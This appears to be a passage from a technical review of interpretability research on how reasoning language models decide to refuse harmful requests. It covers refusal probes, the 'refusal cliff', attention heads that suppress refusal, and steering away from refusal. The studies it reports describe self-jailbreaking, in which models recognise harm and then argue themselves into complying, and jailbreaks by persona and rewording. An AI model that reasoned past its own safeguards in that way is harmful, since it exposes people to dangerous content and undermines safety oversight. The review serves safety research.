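Work on models that handle images as well as text also favours early intervention. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, used a safety classifier to monitor each reasoning step and inserted "Wait, think safely" when a step looked unsafe. The attack success rate fell steeply when they allowed this only in the first one to three steps, and allowing it in later steps as well added little. But late steering may have added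 little because early steering had already fixed the problem. Testing late steering alone would require leaving the early steps unsteered.

### Early signals and late mechanisms

Later reasoning steps can affect an outcome even when it is predictable from the first token. Suppose a model's reasoning reliably leads it to refuse whenever a request mentions explosives. A probe could predict the refusal from the first token, even if the model would comply without the reasoning.

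Evidence from other tasks gives more reason for caution. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) showed that a probe can detect what a model is about to write instead of what it will conclude. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in a puzzle, the probe recovered that candidate 97 percent of the time and the final answer only 22 percent of the time, close to chance. In Qwen3-8B, on general-knowledge questions with reasoning on, the final answer was easier to recover than the candidate about to be named. A strong probe reading may therefore reflect a settled answer in some settings, but it doesn't prove that the answer is settled.

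A signal can also have no effect at the point where it is easiest to read. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Probes read this representation best at layer 8, but changing it there did not affect the output. Changes began to have an effect only near layer 36. This result concerns layers rather than positions in a trace, but a signal that probes can read at the first token could similarly have no effect there.

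A better test would be to intervene on the vector that the probe reads. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this for a model's decision whether to call an external tool. They could often read the choice before the reasoning began, and steering the model along the direction for that choice reversed it in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning then often justified the new choice. Ri and colleagues' probe results include no such intervention for refusal, and the wide range in the tool-calling results suggests that it might succeed in some models and mostly fail in others.

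The outcome of a reasoning trace need not be set at the first token, even if the later part of the trace has no effect on it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that on general reasoning tasks, models often move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. Steps after that point don't change the answer's probability, but the ones before it may still affect which answer the model reaches.

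The intervention results are limited for a different reason. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so forcing a trace to begin with "Safety" changes the reasoning that follows as well as the vector at the first token. The forced word could work by leading the model to argue for refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues likewise found that small differences in the opening sentence can determine whether a distilled model refuses.

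Forcing the first word could also affect the end of the trace. According to Yin and colleagues, attention heads at the thinking-end template lower the refusal signal after a long trace. If those heads draw on the reasoning, a trace that argues for refusal from its first word may not trigger the drop. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that SafeToken keeps the refusal projection higher during the reasoning that follows, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't test it. Measuring the refusal score through the closing tag, with and without the forced word, would show whether the word prevents the cliff or makes the model refuse in some other way.

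## The view that the written reasoning decides

A third view is that the model refuses or answers according to the conclusion it reaches in its written reasoning, and the last few tokens only carry out that conclusion. On this view, unlike the first-token view, the middle of the trace helps determine the outcome. The view also implies, unlike the refusal cliff, that a person reading the trace could usually predict a harmful answer.

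When a model writes two different traces for the same request, the weights and the request are identical, and only the sampled tokens differ. So if one trace ends in a refusal and the other in a set of instructions, the words in the traces must account for most of the difference, apart from chance in the wording of the answer itself. Researchers need to measure how often that happens and whether the meaning of the words is what matters.

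### Five traces for each request

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how often it happens in a paper first posted in July 2025 and revised in May 2026. They collected 1,946 clearly harmful or borderline requests from five benchmarks. For this test they added 500 more borderline requests, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so much of the main set. Each of their four models wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers to each request. The StrongREJECT grader scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

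They then compared two standard deviations. One covers all the answers to a request, whichever trace they followed. The other covers only the answers that share a trace, averaged over the traces:

$$\sigma[s_i] \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j=1}^{k_i}\sigma[s_{ij}]$$

Here $s_i$ holds all the scores for request $i$, $s_{ij}$ holds the scores that followed trace $j$, and $k_i$ is the number of traces. In the paper's example, there are two traces, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The spread over all the answers is 0.5, but the spread within each trace is 0, so the choice of trace explains all of the spread. If the choice of trace made no difference, the two spreads would be about the same.

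| Model | Mean score | Average spread over all answers | Average spread with the trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest case. Once it has written a trace, it gives practically the same outcome every time.

The halving in the two distilled models is harder to interpret, because this measure falls somewhat even when the trace has no effect. Suppose 24 of the 25 answers are refusals and one complies by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is about 0.20. Within four of the traces it is 0 and within the fifth it is 0.40, for an average of 0.08, so the measure drops by more than half even though the traces had no effect. Shuffling the answers among the traces at random would show how much of the drop is real. Some of it certainly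 is, since every model had requests like the two-trace example, with a standard deviation near 0.5 overall and near 0 within each trace. The drop of about 93 percent in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for this artefact to produce.

Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model's outcome could be settled during the reasoning trace and still be the same each time, so a small spread over all the answers doesn't show that it was settled before the reasoning began.

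These results are evidence against the idea that everything is fixed at the first token, but much weaker evidence against the cliff. Fixing the trace also fixes everything the attention heads can attend to at the closing tag, so if the refusal signal collapses in the template after a particular trace, it will collapse there every time the team reuses that trace. One would expect a spread of 0.003 whether the text determines the outcome as the model writes it or the last few tokens respond consistently to the text.

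### Where in the trace the outcome settles

To find out which part of the trace matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. If all ten completions end the same way, the outcome has settled by that point.

They did this for 32 requests each in R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In R1-8B, the spread dropped sharply near the start of the trace, in many cases after a single sentence, and stayed low. In GPT-OSS-20B, it shrank gradually over the whole trace.

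The team chose these requests because the trace strongly affected the outcome. The spread had to be at least 0.43 over all answers and at most 0.03 within a trace. The experiment therefore shows where the outcome settles when the trace decides it, but not how often the trace decides it.

The team then took opening sentences from R1-8B's own traces, made the model start with each one, and sampled 15 completions. Sentences that mean nearly the same thing led to opposite outcomes. For the identity-theft request, one opening gave an average score of 0.00 and a close paraphrase gave 0.98. The deciding factor seems to be the point of view. In the examples printed in the paper, openings that describe another person asking for something never averaged above 0.07 in R1-8B. Openings in which the model takes on the task itself mostly led to compliance, though with exceptions, and a few made compliance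 and refusal about equally likely.

By the end of its first sentence, the model has adopted one of two stances without weighing anything, and the rest of the trace tends to follow from that stance. The written-reasoning view and the first-token view are therefore close for R1-8B, since a decision in the first 20 or so tokens is nearly a decision at the start. But the request alone doesn't determine which opening the model will sample, so a probe at the first token can't fully predict the outcome for these requests, however well it does on average.

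The same sentences had broadly similar effects in R1-7B, which is good evidence that the text itself produces them. R1-7B was built on a different model, so the sentences could not have brought over anything from R1-8B's internal state. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the association from DeepSeek-R1. They haven't tested this on DeepSeek-R1, and they transferred sentences only from R1-8B to R1-7B.

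They also suggest that distillation may explain why R1-8B behaves differently from GPT-OSS-20B, because a distilled model learns what deliberation looks like without having been rewarded for the conclusions it reaches. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and safety training, and comparing one model of each kind can't show which difference is responsible.

### Keeping, removing and rewriting the trace

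Yang, Meier and colleagues tried to separate the text of the trace from the rest of the model's internal state. They gave R1-8B 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. They varied the trace across conditions, and in most conditions they also steered the model by pushing its vectors away from refusal along a refusal direction.

| Trace | Steering | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
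| Original | Off | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | On | 39–43% |
| Removed | On | 70% |
| Rewritten by the steered model | On | 94% |
| The same rewritten trace | Off | 48% |

More than half of the refusals survived the steering when the original trace was kept, compared with 30 percent when there was no trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that the original text helped maintain the refusals, and that refusal in this model depends partly on the vectors and partly on the written reasoning.

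The last row bears most directly on the written-reasoning view. The model was running normally and only the words had changed, and it answered 48 requests that it had previously refused. The text alone can therefore reverse the outcome, but it failed to do so 52 times. If the text had already determined the outcome before the end of the trace, a trace that led to compliance in one run should nearly always do so in another. The request evidently still affects the outcome, and the model can attend to it directly at every later position.

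The two influences also seem to strengthen each other. Steering with the original trace produced compliance on 39 percent of requests, and the rewritten trace without steering produced it on 48 percent. If the two worked independently, combining them should produce compliance on about 68 percent, but the observed figure was 94 percent.

The gap between 39 and 70 percent could also come from the distance between the request and the answer. Without a trace, R1-8B is in much the same position as an ordinary chat model, where this kind of steering is known to work well. Several hundred tokens of any text in between might weaken it. Testing a neutral trace of the same length would show whether the arguments for refusing matter or only the distance. The team noticed that the original traces stressed ethical reasons and the rewritten ones left them out, but they didn't check this across all the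 samples or test the effect of removing the sentences that give those reasons.

### Traces that note the harm and then argue for complying

If the written reasoning determines the answer, harmful answers should follow traces in which the model reasons its way to helping. Two papers from October 2025 describe such traces and call the pattern self-jailbreaking.

Yong and Bach studied nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including R1-7B and R1-8B. These models gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95 percent of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with fewer than 5 percent for the models they were trained from. Yong and Bach then used GPT-5 to search the traces for sentences in which the model reasons its way past its own safeguards, for example by supposing that the request is for a story or that the law allows an exception. Such sentences appeared before 20 to 60 percent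 of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. To check GPT-5's labels, Yong and Bach annotated 250 traces by hand. When it flagged a trace, it was right 93.9 percent of the time, and it found 93.0 percent of those it should have flagged.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher share in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They gave 2,000 WildJailbreak requests to several models and divided each trace into three stages, in which the model registers the risk, analyses it, and chooses how to respond. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers and a Qwen model to judge whether the first stage had identified the risk. Nearly 80 percent of the unsafe answers they analysed involved self-jailbreaking, where the model recognised the harm and then overrode that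 judgement. The share was 93.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Two human experts checked 200 samples, and their self-jailbreaking labels correlated with the automatic ones at 0.83 and 0.85.

Most of the disagreement between the two papers probably comes from what they count. In the largest of Mao and colleagues' three categories, with 57 to 59 percent of cases, the model decides that a warning or disclaimer makes it acceptable to answer. In another 37 to 41 percent, it reinterprets the user's purpose as innocent, and the rest involve muddled logic. Without the warning category, self-jailbreaking would explain about 40 percent of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers, well within Yong and Bach's range. The papers also use different requests. Many in WildJailbreak already come with an innocent cover story, so a model that assumes good intentions may only be repeating what the user told it, which Yong and Bach's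 definition excludes.

Both papers establish that the pattern is common, but it is less clear whether the self-persuasion causes the harmful answer. Yong and Bach's best evidence comes from 102 traces by s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained on 1,000 science and puzzle problems. When the model reached a self-jailbreaking sentence, they had it rewrite the sentence until it was no longer self-jailbreaking, then compared the effects of the two versions. The original sentences shifted the model's vectors towards compliance by 3.1 units on average and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements had almost no effect. So the sentences do change the model's internal state, but the comparison did not test whether they change its final answers.

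Ri and colleagues did measure final answers, and their results suggest that the written reasoning often doesn't decide them. A trace that notes the harm and then argues for helping contains the kind of shift that seldom changed the answer in their tests. Both their study and Mao and colleagues' include Qwen3-8B, so at least some of its self-jailbreaking may be a justification for an answer it was going to give anyway.

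A model can also argue for complying and then refuse. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B on data that included a small amount of safety reasoning, which sharply reduced its harmful answers. In about 37 percent of the retrained model's safe outputs, the trace still contained self-jailbreaking, meaning arguments for complying.

### Do harmful answers follow harmless traces?

The cliff and the written-reasoning view predict different traces before a harmful answer. If the refusal signal stays strong until the closing tag, the trace should often contain no harmful material, whereas if the written reasoning determines the answer, the trace should already contain it.

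*SafeChain* (2025) reports figures from running Llama Guard separately on the traces and the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models.

| Trace | Answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongREJECT, 95 percent of the unsafe answers followed an unsafe trace, and on WildJailbreak 85 percent did. A safe trace followed by an unsafe answer, the pattern that a last-moment collapse would most naturally suggest, was rare.

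This doesn't refute the cliff, because Llama Guard classifies content and the refusal score comes from vectors. A model might list the steps of a crime in its trace while its vectors still resemble those of a model about to refuse. But then the plateau would be a poor guide to what the model is doing, since the score would stay high while the model was already drafting the harmful answer. Yong and Bach's measurements raise the same doubt, because perceived harm in s1.1-7B falls during the trace, at the sentences where the model persuades itself to comply. Yin and colleagues didn't test that model, and their probe measures something different, so both findings could be right.

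The unsafe traces that ended in safe answers are a problem for the written-reasoning view. On StrongREJECT they make up 39 percent of unsafe traces. Together with the 52 refusals after a rewritten trace and the self-jailbreaking that did not lead to compliance, they suggest that the model can still refuse at the end. At least on StrongREJECT, late reversals towards refusal are much more common than late reversals towards compliance, which is what the cliff is supposed to be.

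### Why removing the trace can work in both directions

Refusals increased when Yin and colleagues cut traces short, but compliance rose from 39 to 70 percent when Yang, Meier and colleagues removed the trace. Both studies include R1-8B, so differences between models can't fully explain the opposite results.

However, Yin and colleagues used requests that their models often answered, while Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests that R1-8B always refused. Perhaps a trace reinforces whichever outcome it leans towards. Removing it would then produce more refusals if it leans towards answering, and fewer if it leans towards refusing.

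Yang, Meier and colleagues report no condition with the trace removed and the steering off, so their 70 percent can't show what removing the trace does on its own. *SafeChain*, the source of Yin and colleagues' method for cutting off the reasoning, reports a result close to the missing one. With an empty trace and no steering, R1-8B gave safe answers to 99.7 percent of the StrongREJECT requests (all but one of 310), compared with 46.6 percent with its usual traces.

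So removing the trace didn't make R1-8B unsafe on requests it normally handled safely. This model doesn't need its reasoning in order to refuse, so the simple version of the view is wrong for it. The trace could still support refusal in a weaker sense. R1-8B refuses almost everything when it can't reason, which leaves almost no room for a trace to add refusals, and any support from the trace would become visible only when something else, such as steering, was pushing the model towards an answer.

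Length alone doesn't explain these results either. *SafeChain* also forced models to keep reasoning by replacing the closing tag each time a model produced it, up to ten times or 10,000 tokens. Safe answers on StrongREJECT rose from 46.6 to 61.3 percent in R1-8B and from 36.4 to 42.2 percent in R1-7B, so more reasoning doesn't always erode refusal. The team guesses that the extra text gives the model a chance to reconsider, which would fit the view that content matters more than the number of tokens.

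Comparing models with reasoning switched on and off, without steering, gives better support for the reinforcement idea. Mao and colleagues found that switching reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers in all three Qwen3 models they tried, from 35.4 to 41.4 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 30.9 to 41.5 percent in the 32-billion one. These changes are much smaller than those in the distilled models. In Ri and colleagues' comparison, reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. That fits its training in deliberative alignment, since its reasoning tends to supply grounds for refusal, while the reasoning of R1-8B and Qwen3 more often supplies a reason to help.

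## What the refusal score measures

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau in the refusal score as an intention to refuse. It could also mean only that the model has recognised the request as harmful. A model can recognise that credit-card fraud is a crime without intending to refuse to explain it. If the plateau reflects only recognition, the drop in the score at the closing tag may not be the loss of an intention to refuse.

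### Gaps in the training data

Yin and colleagues trained the probe on harmful requests that the model refused, taken from AdvBench, and harmless requests that it answered, taken from UltraChat. A complete training set would also include harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Without them, harm and refusal always occur together in the training data. A probe that detected harm and a probe that detected a coming refusal would both classify every example correctly, so the data don't determine which signal the probe learns. It may well have learned some of each.

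The training examples also come from a single position, the last token of the thinking-end template. The last-layer vector there determines the first word of the answer, whereas one from halfway through the trace determines the next word of the reasoning. The paper applies the probe to both kinds of vector but reports its accuracy only for the kind it was trained on.

These gaps affect the two halves of the cliff differently. The probe should be most reliable at the low final score, but that score is less surprising than the high plateau before it. A probe trained to tell apologies from ordinary answers should give a low score just before an ordinary answer, so the low score nearly restates that the model complied. The plateau is more surprising, but the probe wasn't trained on that part of the reasoning. This criticism is an inference from the team's set-up, and they don't discuss it.

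### A constructed example

A small invented probe shows how a cliff could appear without any suppression. Suppose its logit is

$$\text{logit} = 2H + 2A$$

where $H$ is 1 if the model has recognised harm and 0 if it hasn't. $A$ describes the opening that the model is preparing: +1 for a refusal, −1 for a compliant answer and 0 if the model is undecided.

| Case | $H$ | $A$ | Logit | Refusal score |
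|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, end of template, model refuses (used in training) | 1 | +1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Harmless request, end of template, model answers (used in training) | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Harmful request, middle of trace, model undecided | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Harmful request, end of template, model answers | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |

This probe classifies all of its training examples correctly. On a harmful request that the model goes on to answer, the probe's score is 0.88 in the middle of the trace and 0.50 at the end. The model detected the harm throughout and never prepared a refusal. The score fell because the model chose how to begin its answer.

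If the model refuses instead, the score rises from 0.88 to 0.98, which resembles the curves of the well-aligned models.

In the example, the score on a harmless request would fall from 0.50 in the middle of the trace to 0.12 at the end. This looks wrong, because Yin and colleagues see the drop only after harmful requests. Different weights fix this. If the logit is $6H + 4A - 3$, it falls by 4 for both kinds of request, but the score goes from 0.95 to 0.27 on a harmful request that the model answers and from 0.05 to about 0.001 on a harmless one, which would look flat on a graph.

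Plotting logits for harmless requests would therefore be an easy test. If they fall at the closing tag about as much as those for harmful requests, the tag is probably where the model settles on an opening, whatever the request. If they stay flat, the drop is specific to harmful requests, and Yin and colleagues' interpretation becomes more likely.

### Harm and refusal as separate directions

The example assumes that a model can represent harm and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models do. They compared the vectors at two positions, the last token of the request and the last of the fixed tokens after it. At each position, they located a cluster of refused harmful requests and a cluster of accepted harmless ones, the same two cases that Yin and colleagues used. They then checked where accepted harmful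 requests and refused harmless ones fell relative to these clusters.

Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster at the last token of the request, but closer to the accepted cluster at the last template token. Harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless cluster at the first position and the refused cluster at the second. Training on the same two classes can therefore produce a harm detector at one position and a refusal detector at another. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

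Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the team needed another way to tell the two apart. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, pushing the vectors along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

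A reader of the team's LessWrong post objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words that express refusal. If so, even a pure refusal probe may detect an upcoming apology more than a decision to decline.

These results partly support Yin and colleagues, who trained their probe at the last template token, which corresponds to the position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) add to that support in *HARC*. They computed both directions from 300 AdvBench and 300 UltraChat requests, the same sources Yin and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. A probe trained on the last layer at a template token may therefore rely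 less on harm detection than its training data would allow.

But neither study involved a reasoning trace, and neither shows what a direction learned at a template token measures when applied hundreds of tokens earlier. Zhao and colleagues found large differences even between positions a few tokens apart.

Chua and colleagues also measured refusal signals while a model was writing. They built a second refusal direction by comparing refusals of harmful requests with harmful answers to them, so the direction can't reflect harm alone. They applied it to Llama's answers to successful jailbreaks. Two of the three jailbreak types, assigning the model a persona and rewording the request, produced strong harm and refusal signals during the harmful answer. They conclude that the refusal signal came too late to change the outcome. They took each type's reading at the token where its signal peaked,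 which favours high values. Even so, a strong refusal signal partway through a text evidently doesn't mean that the model is about to refuse.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Reasoning models can also recognise harm without refusing. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models, including R1-7B and R1-8B, on 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones from XSTest. They began each trace with a sentence about deciding whether the request was benign or harmful, stopped at "I think this query is", and compared the probabilities of "benign" and "harmful". The reasoning models ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly, about as well as six instruction-tuned models did, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers.

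XSTest's harmful-sounding requests make this a fairly demanding test, but the question itself may prompt a judgement the model wouldn't otherwise make. The result shows that these models can recognise harm when asked, but not what their vectors contain during an ordinary trace.

In and colleagues attribute the gap to how these models learned to reason. Traces about mathematics and code typically restate the problem and then solve it, without deciding whether to help. In one of their examples, a 3-billion-parameter model is asked for a sexist email about a colleague and told to consider whether the request is harmful. It writes that the email would be unethical and then drafts it because the user asked. If this explanation is right, a model partway through its trace may have recognised the harm without having considered refusing, which is the undecided case in the constructed example.

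*SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that vary the amount of computation per token, reports a similar gap inside the vectors. A probe for harm at the last input token reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. At layer 20, 62 of 200 harmful prompts gave a positive danger reading but still led to a harmful answer.

If harm recognition makes up much of the refusal score, unsafe models should have plateaus about as high as those of safe models, because both recognise harm. Yin and colleagues found similar plateaus when they compared poorly aligned models with safer related models.

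### Whether such probes generalise

A probe could also learn something shallower than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on chat models' last-layer vectors at the last token of a prompt, and found that the classifiers relied heavily on phrasing. Accuracy was above 98 percent on data like the training data. But a classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on one collection of harmful requests recognised only 41.7 percent of the requests in AdvBench as harmful.

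The team then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, for example by replacing "bomb" with "bread" in a how-to question. A classifier trained on JailbreakBench requests labelled 91 percent of their harmless rewrites as malicious. For AdvBench the figure was 79 percent, but when the team also changed the phrasing of those rewrites, the classifier labelled 96 percent of them as harmless.

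AdvBench requests are mostly blunt instructions and UltraChat consists of ordinary conversation, so Yin and colleagues' probe could have partly learned to tell these styles apart. Their test on JailbreakBench wouldn't necessarily reveal this, since those requests are direct too. Style can't explain the cliff, because the request stays the same while the score falls, but it could raise the whole curve and make the plateau look more like a refusal than it is.

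More recent results are less discouraging. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 benchmarks and three open models, and tested each probe on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was about 80 out of 100 on two of the harder datasets. Training on several datasets probably helped. AUROC also depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so it doesn't change if all the probe's scores rise by the same amount on new data. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which such a shift can lower. The refusal score is an absolute probability, so a shift would affect it too.

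David and Fomin also found that the text just before the reading position matters. They added an instruction to classify the request, then trained and read the probe at the end of that instruction. The AUC on those two Llama datasets rose to about 90, though the gains across all models and datasets were smaller. Naming the classes only "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming them "malicious" and "benign".

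So what a probe can read at a token depends partly on what the text has just prompted the model to do. The thinking-end template prompts the model to answer, unlike the middle of a trace. David and Fomin didn't study reasoning traces, so this is an analogy, but it is another reason to doubt that the probe measures the same thing in both places.

### Refusals without an apology

Yin and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases. The usual list, from Arditi and colleagues, has twelve, such as "I apologize" and "As an AI". Yang, Meier and colleagues hand-labelled 50 answers from R1-8B, one of the models with a cliff. Matching such phrases identified only 36 percent of the refusals in that sample, though it misclassified none of the compliant answers.

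Yin and colleagues took their second class from harmless requests, so the refusals they missed dropped out of the training data, leaving refusals that open with an apology. In many studies, missed refusals would instead end up among the compliant answers and blur the two classes.

The probe may therefore have learned to predict apologies. If R1-8B refused the identity-theft request by writing that the crime ruins lives and suggesting a debt adviser, the first word of the answer could resemble the start of a compliant one, and the refusal score before it could be low. The curve would then show a cliff even though the model refused. Fifty answers from one model are too few to estimate how often this happens. Comparing final refusal scores with labels from a judge model would measure it. The phrase list couldn't be used for this because it would classify the same answer as compliance.

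### Single-token readings

The averaged curves may also hide how much the score moves within a trace. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) tracked probe readings through the traces of seven reasoning models, including R1-8B. When the probes read one token at a time, the predicted probability of a harmful answer changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens. These readings also predicted the outcome poorly, with an average AUROC of 72.0 out of 100. Probes that kept the strongest activations from all the tokens so far reached 92.5.

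Their probes were small non-linear networks that combined several layers and predicted harmful answers instead of refusals, so the size of the jumps may differ for Yin and colleagues' linear probe. But that probe also reads one token at a time, and averaging over many traces would turn any large swings into a smooth plateau.

The swings would also make the misalignment score depend on whether the plateau score is an average or a maximum. If a trace alternates between 0.9 and 0.6 and ends at 0.5, its misalignment score is 0.25 with the average and 0.40 with the maximum. A maximum over hundreds of fluctuating readings will nearly always be high, whether or not the model was likely to refuse.

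### Evidence for an intention to refuse

Yin and colleagues could reply that their probe did well on JailbreakBench, where R1-7B gives harmful answers to nearly a third of the requests. If the test included those answers, a probe that detected only harm would have misclassified them, so high accuracy would show that the probe reads more than harm at the last template token. The low final scores also suggest this. But both results concern the end of the template, and the dispute is mainly about the middle of the trace.

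Well-aligned models show no cliff, but this doesn't help us choose between the two readings of the plateau. Under either reading, a model that recognises harm and then prepares a refusal should show no fall in the score.

Switching off a few attention heads reduces harmful answers, which links the final refusal score to behaviour. This ablation result is consistent with both readings, because removing heads that push towards an answer could make a model refuse whether it had already planned to refuse or had only recognised the harm.

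The experiment with shortened traces, which made the models refuse more often, is better evidence than any of these. A model that would refuse if it had to answer partway through its reasoning has something like an intention to refuse at that point, whatever the probe's score. The interruption itself may have caused some of the refusals, but this is the only result that measures the model's disposition partway through the reasoning without relying on the probe.

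### The plateau and the valley

The plateau seems to conflict with the U-shaped curve that Ri and colleagues found. Yin and colleagues' refusal score is highest in the middle of the trace, where Ri and colleagues' measure separates refused and answered requests the least.

The two findings fit together if nearly all harmful requests have high refusal scores in the middle of the trace, whether or not the model will refuse them. For example, requests the model will refuse might average 0.93 there and those it will answer 0.91, which gives a high plateau but a gap of only 0.02. If the two groups then end at 0.97 and 0.15, the gap grows to 0.82. The fall in the refusal score and the rise at the end of the U-shape would then be the same event. Neither team tested this, and varied wording may explain part of the dip in the middle of the U-shape.

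This explanation weakens the idea of refusal intention. If both groups score about 0.92 midway, the score at that point is almost useless for predicting which requests the model will refuse. It also can't be an accurate probability of refusal for R1-7B, which refuses only about two thirds of JailbreakBench requests.

The high separation at the first token remains unexplained, because the refusal score is still climbing there. The probe that Ri and colleagues trained at that token may use features that Yin and colleagues' probe does not.

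Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome rarely changes once a fifth of the trace is written, yet vectors from the middle of the trace separate the outcomes poorly. The information may be spread over earlier tokens instead of being repeated in each new vector. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes did much better when they combined many tokens, which fits this explanation. The model could then gather the information through attention at the closing tag, before starting the answer. If so, the outcome becomes easy to read in a single vector only at the last few tokens, even though it may have been settled long before.

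### A probe that could decide

A better probe would distinguish harmful requests that the model refuses from harmful requests that it answers, so that recognising harm wouldn't help. Researchers would train a separate probe at each position, instead of applying one trained at the end of the template to the whole trace. Ri and colleagues come closest to this, because they measured the distance between refused and answered harmful requests at every position, but they trained their trace probe only at the first token.

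The best examples would be pairs of traces for the same request, one ending in refusal and one in compliance, which would also remove differences in topic and phrasing. Yamaguchi and colleagues found requests that led to both outcomes for each of their four models. A judge model should label the answers, and the final test should use requests from a collection not used to train the probe.

If these probes could distinguish the two outcomes in the middle of the trace, the vectors there would already contain the outcome, even though the plateau in the refusal score doesn't show it. The closing tag would then be the wrong place to look for the decision. If the probes performed near chance until the template and then improved sharply, Yin and colleagues would be right that the two kinds of trace look alike until the last few tokens.

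The second result would still not show whether the shared state is an intention to refuse or only recognition of harm. To find out, researchers could stop the same traces at each position, sample several answers and compare the share of refusals with the refusal score. If about 90 percent of the answers from a point with a score of 0.9 were refusals, the score would be measuring refusal at that point. If the share were closer to half, the plateau would mostly reflect recognition of harm.

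## Whether a small set of attention heads causes the drop

Yin and colleagues attribute the fall in the refusal score at the thinking-end template to a small set of attention heads, which they call Refusal Suppression Heads. They measured each head's effect on the probe's reading at the cliff. When they switched off the heads that lowered the reading most, the models gave far fewer harmful answers.

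If a few heads at the closing tag cause the drop, then "suppressed" is a fair description of what happens to the refusal. But switching off heads can also reduce harmful answers for reasons unrelated to the cliff. For example, it might damage the model's ability to write a useful answer.

### Why the team looked at heads

The template tokens are the same for every request, so only attention can make the model's activations at those tokens differ between requests. Yin and colleagues infer that certain heads pick up something specific in the earlier text, and that this switches the model from refusing to answering. They expected most heads to carry over features that support refusal, and a few to add signals that compete with it.

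This reasoning is sound about where the difference enters, but it doesn't show which component lowers the refusal score. A head could copy neutral information to the closing tag, such as the fact that the trace ends with a finished plan, and an MLP there could use that information to make an answer more likely. The drop would then depend on the head even though the head's output didn't directly lower the refusal score. The paper also doesn't identify the earlier text that supposedly triggers the switch.

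### Scoring one head at a time

To trace the heads, the team took one head's output at the cliff, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and passed the result through the layer's output matrix, which converts it into a vector of the same size as the residual stream. This vector, $\Delta h$, is what the head alone writes. They then gave it to the probe:

$$s = W^\top \Delta h + b$$

The score $s$ is a logit, not a probability.

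Suppose the residual stream has only three entries, and the probe has weights $W = (2, -1, 1)$ and constant $b = 0.5$. Four invented heads might then score as follows.

| Head | Layer | $\Delta h$ | $W^\top \Delta h$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | (0.5, 0.0, 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| B | 20 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.0) | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 27 | (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| D | 30 | (−0.2, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.6 | −0.1 |

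Head A promotes refusal, head C strongly suppresses it and head D suppresses it a little. Head B is neutral, and it scores 0.5 instead of 0 only because the formula adds $b$ to every head's score. (The paper describes scores near 1 as promoting refusal and scores near 0 as suppressing it, which would suit a probability better than a logit. The ranking of the heads is the same either way.)

If everything else in the residual stream contributes −0.3, the full logit is −0.3 + 1.2 + 0.0 − 2.5 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −1.7, which gives a refusal score of 0.15. Without head C, the logit would be 0.8 and the refusal score would be 0.69.

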